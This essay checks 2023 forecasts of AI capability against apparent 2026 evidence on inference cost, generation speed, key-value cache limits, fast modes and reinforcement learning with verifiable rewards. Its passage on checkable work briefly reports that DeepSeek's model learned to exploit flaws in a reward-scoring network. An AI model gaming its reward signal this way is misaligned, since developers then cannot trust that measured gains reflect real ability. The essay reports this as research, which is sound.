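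Business spending in 2026 fits either view. According to Roytburg, the 1% of Ramp's customers that use AI most intensively spend about $7,200 per employee per month, or $86,000 a year, and they cut that by nearly 10% in August. Frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. This could mean the best models cost more than their extra ability is worth. Ramp's chief economist suggested instead that mid-tier models had become good enough for most purposes. Spending figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right without a record of the work done.

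Repeating the test on 2027 models, again with spending limits, would be more informative. The reanalysis will have held up if horizons under a limit of 1/32 of human cost keep doubling as fast as horizons without a limit. If they start to fall behind, the gap will show the size of the divergence that Ord predicted.

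## How fast a reasoning model finishes a task

Long reasoning takes time as well as money. When Steinhardt forecast that models would work at five times human speed, he meant that they would generate about 2,500 tokens a minute, compared with the 500 he attributed to a person. His forecast of generation rates was close. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, generates 52.8 tokens a second. That is 6.3 times the human rate. But generation rate measures working speed only if a model needs about as many tokens as a person for the same task, and reasoning models often need many more.

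### From tokens per second to time per task

The time a model takes to finish a task is

time = S/r + W

where S is the number of tokens it has to generate one after another, r is its generation rate, and W is the time it spends waiting for tools, tests and experiments.

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second, 12 times the rate of human thought, and never has to wait. At Steinhardt's figure of 30,000 tokens for an hour of human work, the model finishes that work in five minutes. At 100,000 tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, it takes 17 minutes, and at 1 million, the high end, it takes 2.8 hours. The model is slower than the person if an hour of human work needs more than 360,000 tokens.

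The high end probably overstates S, because those counts seem to include text that the model only reads. Erdil explains that a server can process input tokens in parallel, so reading adds much less time than writing. The estimate of 57,000 to 115,000 output tokens, based on the cost of GPT-5's attempts, gives 10 to 19 minutes.

An agent works in many short steps, and each is a new request, so small delays add up. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists two test runs of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first token arrived after 0.35 seconds with a single user, and after 4.25 seconds when 64 users shared a system with slightly older chips. Over 200 steps, those delays total 70 seconds and about 14 minutes. Running experiments can take even longer. In the NanoGPT contest that METR used, testing one change meant training a model for about 86 seconds, so a hundred tests in a row would take about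 2.4 hours, however fast the agent generated text.

Longer reasoning also slows a model down more than a larger pretraining run does for a similar gain in capability. Erdil finds that the speed of a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Under the Chinchilla law, ten times more pretraining compute means a model 3.2 times larger, which would run about 1.8 times slower. A chain of thought ten times longer takes ten times as long, and by the older exchange rates it gives at most about the same gain.

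### Why long reasoning slows each token

To generate a token, a model uses a mechanism called attention, which compares the current position in the text with every earlier one. The cache that saves the server from reprocessing old text holds two sets of numbers for each earlier token in every layer, known as keys and values. The size of this key-value cache in bytes is

cache = 2 × L × h × d × p × n × b

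where L is the number of layers, h is the number of key sets in each layer, d is the length of each set, p is the number of bytes per stored number, n is the length of the text in tokens, and b is the number of users in the batch. The 2 counts keys and values.

Erdil uses Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, as an example. Its cache takes about 360 KB per token, so a user with 100,000 tokens of text needs 36 GB, while the model's parameters take 244 GB. The chips read the parameters once for the whole batch but read each user's cache separately. With more than about seven such users, they spend more time reading the caches than the parameters.

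An H100 holds 80 GB and can read 3.3 TB a second. Once the parameters are in memory, a server with eight H100s has room for 11 users with 100,000 tokens each. Reading everything in memory takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 41 tokens a second. If the same 11 users had only 10,000 tokens each, the reading would take 11 milliseconds and each user could get 93 tokens a second. Alternatively, the operator could serve 110 users with 10,000 tokens each at the slower speed, which would cut the cost of each token tenfold. These speeds are upper limits because they leave out communication delays between chips.

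At $2 an hour for an H100, Erdil estimates that reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens when the text is 100,000 tokens long. Because the cache grows with each new token, the total cost of reading it grows with the square of the length of the chain of thought. On Erdil's figures, cache reading would cost about 30 cents for a chain of 100,000 tokens and about $30 for a chain of 1 million. Agents can avoid much of this cost by summarizing their work and continuing from the summary, but the summary may leave out something they later need.

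Faster arithmetic would hardly help. For Mistral Large 2, attention does about 12 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads, but an H100 can do about 300 in the time it takes to read a byte. The chip therefore uses only about 4% of its arithmetic capacity when cache reading dominates. A larger batch doesn't raise that share, because each added user adds another cache to read. The 2023 projections counted only FLOP, so they overestimated how much long reasoning a cluster could do.

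DeepSeek-V3 reduces the problem by compressing its cache to about 60 KB per token, a sixth the size of Mistral's, but this requires more arithmetic. Operators also move caches from the chips' fast memory to ordinary memory or disks, which SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes as necessary for long conversations.

Newer hardware helps too. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents, measured with this index and chip sales data, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimating the number of model copies from FLOP alone would have understated the 4.6-fold growth by almost half.

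### The k-squared rule and the fast modes of 2026

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, Steinhardt recognized that attention over long text was a weak point in his k-squared rule, because chips cannot reach full utilization on it. He thought this would change little. He reasoned that if memory limited utilization to 10%, the operator would in effect already be running at k = 10 and could have the hundredfold speed-up. Many chips can share the work of reading from memory, but the communication delays that Erdil identified still limit the speed.

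Erdil's calculations suggest that the speed limit is close, even with short texts. For five well-known models on H100s, the setups that best balanced speed and price ran at 61 to 128 tokens a second. The highest speed at any price was only 1.6 to 2 times that, far short of the 25-fold gain that the k-squared rule implies for five times the price.

In 2026, AI companies began to sell faster versions of their leading models at higher prices, which can be used to test the rule. In February, Anthropic introduced its first, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that cost six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Speed* describes a similar option in Codex, the company's coding agent. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed fast output from Fable 5.2 at $80 per million tokens, twice the standard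 price given in *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also charges twice the standard price for the fast version of Opus 5.5.

| Fast mode | Price multiple | Speed-up offered | Speed-up by the k-squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6 | 2.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 2 | up to 2.5 | 4 |

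Every fast mode falls short of the rule, though the latest ones come much closer. They also support part of it, because they more than double the speed for double the price. The comparison is rough because prices include profit, and Anthropic may have set its first price high to ration scarce capacity. None of these modes offers close to a 25-fold gain.

Much larger gains came from different hardware. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on chips from Cerebras. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, so data that would otherwise travel between GPUs can stay on a single chip. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that the model was about 15 times as fast as its predecessor. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 ran at 68.2 tokens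 a second, or about 170 in fast mode.

In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that the full GPT-5.6 Sol could run on the same kind of chip at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, or 6.4 times the human rate, and an Ultrafast speed of up to 90 times the human rate. Both are close to Steinhardt's 5 and 125, although he expected the second to come from dividing the work among more GPUs, not from a new kind of chip. Under his rule, a 14-fold speedup should cost 3.7 times as much. OpenAI had published no price by mid-August (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview*), and access was limited.

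Generating text faster shortens only the part of a task spent generating text. Anthropic notes that its fast mode mainly increases output speed and not how soon the first token arrives. If a task spends a third of its time waiting and the rest generating text, generating tokens 2.5 times faster makes the whole task 1.7 times faster. A 14-fold gain makes it 2.6 times faster, and no gain in generation speed can make it more than three times faster. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where customers have less reason to pay for speed.

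### What can run in parallel

The limit on generation speed applies to each chain of text separately. An online post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, gives the example of a model that needs 20 milliseconds for a forward pass. The model can produce only 50 tokens a second in sequence, but a server can process many requests in the same 20 milliseconds. S in the formula above therefore counts only the longest run of tokens that depend on one another.

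Independent attempts at the same problem are the easiest work to run in parallel, and the o3 preview ran many of them at once on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Even its low setting seems to have involved more parallel work than the number of samples suggests. If each sample had been a single chain of 56,000 tokens, the model would have had to generate about 700 tokens a second per chain to finish in 1.3 minutes, nearly seven times the top speed Erdil calculated for GPT-4 on H100s.

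A team of agents can also divide a task into parts. If a fraction f of the tokens has to come in sequence and n agents share the rest equally, then

S = total tokens × (f + (1 − f)/n)

At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need 2.8 hours to finish a task of 1 million tokens. If a fifth of those tokens must be generated in sequence, ten agents would need 47 minutes and a thousand would need 33, so most of the time saved comes from the first ten. In practice a team would save less, because agents use extra tokens to read one another's work and combine the results.

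Some tasks are hard to split into parts that can run at the same time. In debugging, the result of one test determines what to try next, and each step of a proof may depend on the one before. A long chain of thought in which the model corrects a mistake is sequential in the same way. Running separate attempts in parallel can raise the chance that one succeeds, but it doesn't shorten any of them.

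Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, does introduce some parallel work into a single chain. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − α^γ)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, this is 3.4, and a draft of unlimited length would raise it only to 5. The real gain is smaller because drafting takes time. In Erdil's model, the technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by about 12%.

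### Elapsed time on real tasks

Benchmarks usually report scores and costs, but less often report completion times. One exception is GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* cites initial results in which models did certain tasks about 100 times faster than human experts.

At that rate, an hour of an expert's work takes 36 seconds, and a model running at 100 tokens a second can write only 3,600 tokens in that time. That is about an eighth of Steinhardt's figure and far below GPT-5's counts on METR's software tasks. A likely reason is that much professional work is producing documents, which is much slower for people than thinking. The comparison also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting results. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, the speedup falls from 100-fold to 9-fold.

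Models are much slower when they have to operate software step by step. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for that model and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%. OpenAI simulated the latency behind these times and does not compare them with human times, so they don't show how much faster or slower the models are than people. They do show that a developer can nearly halve the time per task by making the model more efficient. On Mind2Web, another test of computer use, OpenAI attributes a 1.9-fold speedup to both a more efficient model and faster software around it.

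### Five times human speed, task by task

The table tests how much of Steinhardt's forecast still holds, using 2026 generation rates and the token counts for an hour of human work. It gives a model's speed relative to a person's, assuming that the model generates all tokens in sequence and never waits. A value of 2 means the model finishes in half the time a person takes.

| Tokens per hour of human work | Standard speed (53 tokens a second) | Fast mode (132 tokens a second) | Ultrafast (750 tokens a second) |
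|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (Steinhardt) | 6.4 | 16 | 90 |
| 100,000 (GPT-5, low end) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 1 million (GPT-5, high end) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 2.7 |

For a software task near the low end of GPT-5's range, "five times human speed" is about right in fast mode and two or three times too high at standard speed. For a task at the high end, it is wrong by a factor of ten or more in either mode. For the professional writing in GDPval, it is much too low. Steinhardt's range of half to twenty times human speed covers most of the standard and fast-mode values. He meant it to express uncertainty about how fast a future model would be, but it now describes how much a single model's speed can vary between tasks.

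Models also gain time by working through nights and weekends. At standard speed and a million tokens per hour of human work, a model that needs no help would take nearly nine days of continuous work to finish a job that takes an employee a 40-hour week. That is only slightly longer than the employee takes in calendar time.

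## Which capabilities advanced fastest

Models have improved much faster at some kinds of work than at others. In 2023, Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He predicted that it would prove clearly stated theorems better than most professional mathematicians. He gave even odds that, given five random theorems from a combinatorics journal, the model would solve more of them than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and solve them faster than the median time. At the time, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028.

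He also expected such a model to have the greatest effect on work that met three conditions. The model had to be good at the necessary skills compared with people, any outside data had to be quick and cheap to collect, and the task had to either divide into parts the model could do reliably or provide automatic feedback to keep it on course. Mathematics meets all three, and so does much of machine-learning research, where he expected models to run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction. Physical work fails the second condition because data from the physical world is expensive. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself in 2030.

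### Why checkable work came first

Steinhardt mostly treated automatic feedback as a way to help a finished model do its work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also used it to train models, which changed the order in which abilities arrived. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that people often cannot demonstrate how to reach an answer but can check whether it is right. A developer can use the same check first to train the model and later to pick a correct answer out of many attempts.

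Gains from reinforcement learning should appear first on tasks where a program can verify the result, because a neural network that scores answers is a poor substitute for such a program. DeepSeek found that its model learned to exploit the flaws in one of these networks.

The dates broadly fit this explanation. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, about three years before Metaculus's median date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

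Hacking also has a clear test of success, since an intruder either gets into a system or does not. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

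Progress on ordinary professional work came later. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by people. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the benchmark three months after the Olympiad results, reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for two other leading models.

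A rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is fairly fast. The lack of an automatic check seems to have delayed progress on this work but not prevented it. The index alone does not show whether the gains came from better pretraining, from skills learned on checkable tasks or from new ways to score open-ended work.

The two kinds of results are also judged by different standards. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard failed attempts and needs only one success, while a freelance client receives a single project and needs it to be good. Part of the gap between famous theorems and a 41% success rate therefore comes from how people use the answers, and would exist even if a model were equally capable at both.

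### Comparisons across domains

METR's time horizon allows a more systematic comparison because it measures every kind of task by how long it takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, and looks for the same pattern in other domains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarizes the result as similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

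In early results from this work, horizons for software, mathematics contests, science questions and video understanding were roughly similar, while those for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter. Models may have been worse at reading screens and carrying out long sequences of clicks. Verifiability cannot explain the gap, since a program can often check whether a computer task ended correctly.

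If horizons grow at similar rates in most domains, a domain that starts with a short horizon stays behind by a roughly constant number of years. For example, a domain with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is almost four years at seven months per doubling and a little over two years at four months. But METR's method needs tasks that someone can score and time, so it leaves out much of the work for which automatic checks are hardest to build. Similar trends in the domains it can measure are therefore weak evidence about the rest.

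### New ability or greater reliability

Forecasts depend partly on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, pretraining still limits what a model can do, much as the 2023 forecasters assumed. If it adds abilities, progress also depends on how many good checkable problems developers can create.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one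 mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and found at least one sound solution to most of those problems. They also found, in a test covering only two problems, that the original model was already likely to write the trained model's answers. By contrast, a model distilled from R1, meaning trained on R1's written solutions, beat its original version at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something new.

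Even if this interpretation is right, the practical gain is large, because most users cannot pick the one correct answer out of 128. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. Better reliability on familiar steps can look like a new ability to do long tasks.

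Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer another explanation for the falling pass@k. Training usually samples about eight answers to each problem. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, which can make it miss solutions to other problems.

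Chen and colleagues' experiments on a seven-billion-parameter model fit this account. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

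A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some apparently new abilities may be ones the model already had but rarely showed. The result from training only on failed problems is stronger evidence of new abilities, though it comes from small models and a single training set.

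Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to rule out prior knowledge by inventing a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game. On one family of these puzzles, a four-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions had no effect, because every attempt earned zero. The researchers began instead by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model almost never succeeded for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

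This result is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from no measurable success to mastery. It also shows that a yes-or-no check may not be enough, because training needs a signal that measures partial progress. Software tests provide one easily, but for many other tasks partial credit is harder to define than success. In related experiments, the new skills transferred to harder versions of the same problems and to combinations of them, but transferred poorly to problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

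These findings may be compatible if training builds new abilities from skills a model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models learn to solve complex problems by improving at smaller steps they can already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves existing abilities but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what a model can do.

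The effect of longer training is less clear. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) holds that training narrows a model's abilities at first but can expand them if it continues, whereas Chen and colleagues found that longer training made the narrowing worse. But they repeated the same 7,500 or so problems 20 times, so their result may reflect running out of useful problems more than the effect of long training in general.

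All of these experiments used models well behind the frontier. The proofs of 2026 show that frontier systems can find arguments that no person had found, but those systems also had better pretraining and far more inference compute, so we can't tell from the proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Transfer to work without automatic checks

Experiments have given conflicting results on how far skills learned on mathematics and code carry over to other work. If they carried over fully, it would matter little that only some tasks can be checked automatically.

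Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9% on the kinds of tasks each model had been trained on and fell by 3.2% on other kinds. They then trained three copies of a small model, one each on mathematics, code and questions that require broad knowledge. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but neither improved performance on legal, financial or medical questions. Training on the knowledge questions improved performance on mathematics and code.

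*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result with a larger model of 14 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model's average score on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in conversation, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. The score of a copy trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions fell to 21.1%. But most of the reinforcement-learning model's gain came from one test, where its score rose from 10% to 28.2%, while its score for following instructions barely changed. The original model had not been taught to hold a conversation, so some of the gain may reflect better-formatted answers.

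The type of reward matters as well as the type of task. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately, using 5,000 training prompts each time. They trained one version of a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a program checking its answers, and another on ordinary conversation, with rewards from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences.

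| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved responses to open-ended requests much less. This counts against the view that progress depends on automatic checks, since developers evidently can train useful skills without them, at least on this scale.

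The automatic check still had an advantage on the hardest mathematics, and the runs were short, at 60 training iterations. DeepSeek's trouble with reward models came from training on them for too long. A check that a model cannot exploit may therefore matter most in long runs, where a developer wants to improve performance far beyond its starting point, but the small experiments did not test this.

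Researchers have also tried to extend the training itself. *RLPR* (2025) replaces the checking program with the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. This works for questions whose answers can be phrased in many ways, but it still needs a reference answer, which usually doesn't exist for a business plan or a piece of design work.

Skills can fail to carry over even within a domain where answers can be checked. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model to work backwards from a short program's output to the inputs that could produce it. The model reached about 90% accuracy on problems like those it had practised, mostly by reasoning through the program's steps. On harder variants, it often stopped doing this and guessed inputs one after another. Accuracy fell to 6% on the variant that differed most, in which inputs and outputs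 had different lengths.

Adding problems with only one correct input restored much of the better strategy, even though the added problems were less like the hard variants than the original practice problems were. More varied training may therefore fix such failures, but only after a developer discovers them. This makes it risky to infer a broad ability from a high score on one kind of problem.

### Whether progress as a whole sped up

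Broad measures of capability rose faster after reasoning models arrived. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its own index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and tested how well they predicted later results. For all but WeirdML, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

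Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores on its main index rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models also started about 5 points above the trend for other models on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. That gap equals about nine months of earlier progress.

The size of this contrast depends on where the earlier trend starts. Epoch AI started it with GPT-4, and the best score on the index rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next year, the best score among models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning rose 11 points, not far below the later rate of 14 points a year. These endpoints are also somewhat arbitrary, but the gain suggests that progress had sped up before reasoning models took the lead. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI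 dated the change to April 2024 and estimated rates of about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it, using older data that it considers highly uncertain.

Another problem is that Epoch AI labels every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the later trend also includes gains from pretraining, better tools and anything else that changed after February 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that reinforcement learning, longer answers and greater inference compute all spread within a few months of one another. Timing alone therefore cannot separate their effects.

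The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that work with results that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. WeirdML showed no acceleration, even though a program can score it. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for its conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. If so, automatic scoring allows rapid progress only when developers use it in training. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

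### Which forecasts were right, and for what reason

Steinhardt's forecast about hacking came closest to being right for the reason he gave. He expected models to search through more code than people have the patience for, and noted that it is easy to check whether an attack works. A model could therefore practise on open-source software on its own machine and use the results as training data. He was essentially describing reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, more than a year before o1.

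His mathematics forecast came true early, but only partly for the reasons he expected. He extrapolated from scores on MATH, where the best model had gained more than 30 points in a year. He listed better chains of thought and autoformalization (translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check) among the likely sources of further progress, and both proved important. But he expected them to continue an existing trend, and did not foresee that developers would train models to reason at length and then use more computation on each problem. Metaculus's date for the Olympiad gold medal was about three years too late, although its forecasters also knew that AI was improving quickly at mathematics.

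Models also moved from programming exercises to practical coding work sooner than extrapolating from the exercises would have suggested. Steinhardt cited a Metaculus median forecast of 2027 for a score of 80% on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Hu and colleagues report that by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% on a version of SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Because the tests are different, this result does not show whether the APPS forecast was right.

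Steinhardt's guess that GPT2030 could work alone for several days also looks about right for software, and models appear to be reaching that level several years early. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Extrapolating for twelve months at one doubling every four to seven months gives between 16 and 39 hours, or two to five working days. However, this time horizon reflects a 50% chance of success, which is too low for work that nobody checks. METR also compares the models with people who are new to a project, not experienced staff. Steinhardt expected better reliability to make longer work possible, but the main method was rewarding models for finishing long tasks correctly.

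One of his boldest forecasts, that copies of a model would learn very quickly by pooling their experience, has less support so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether models learn from their mistakes when they play a complicated board game repeatedly. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had found little evidence that they do. The benchmark does not directly test his forecast, which involved updating the parameters that all copies share. But that approach still requires someone to decide which experiences are worth learning from, which is much easier when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.
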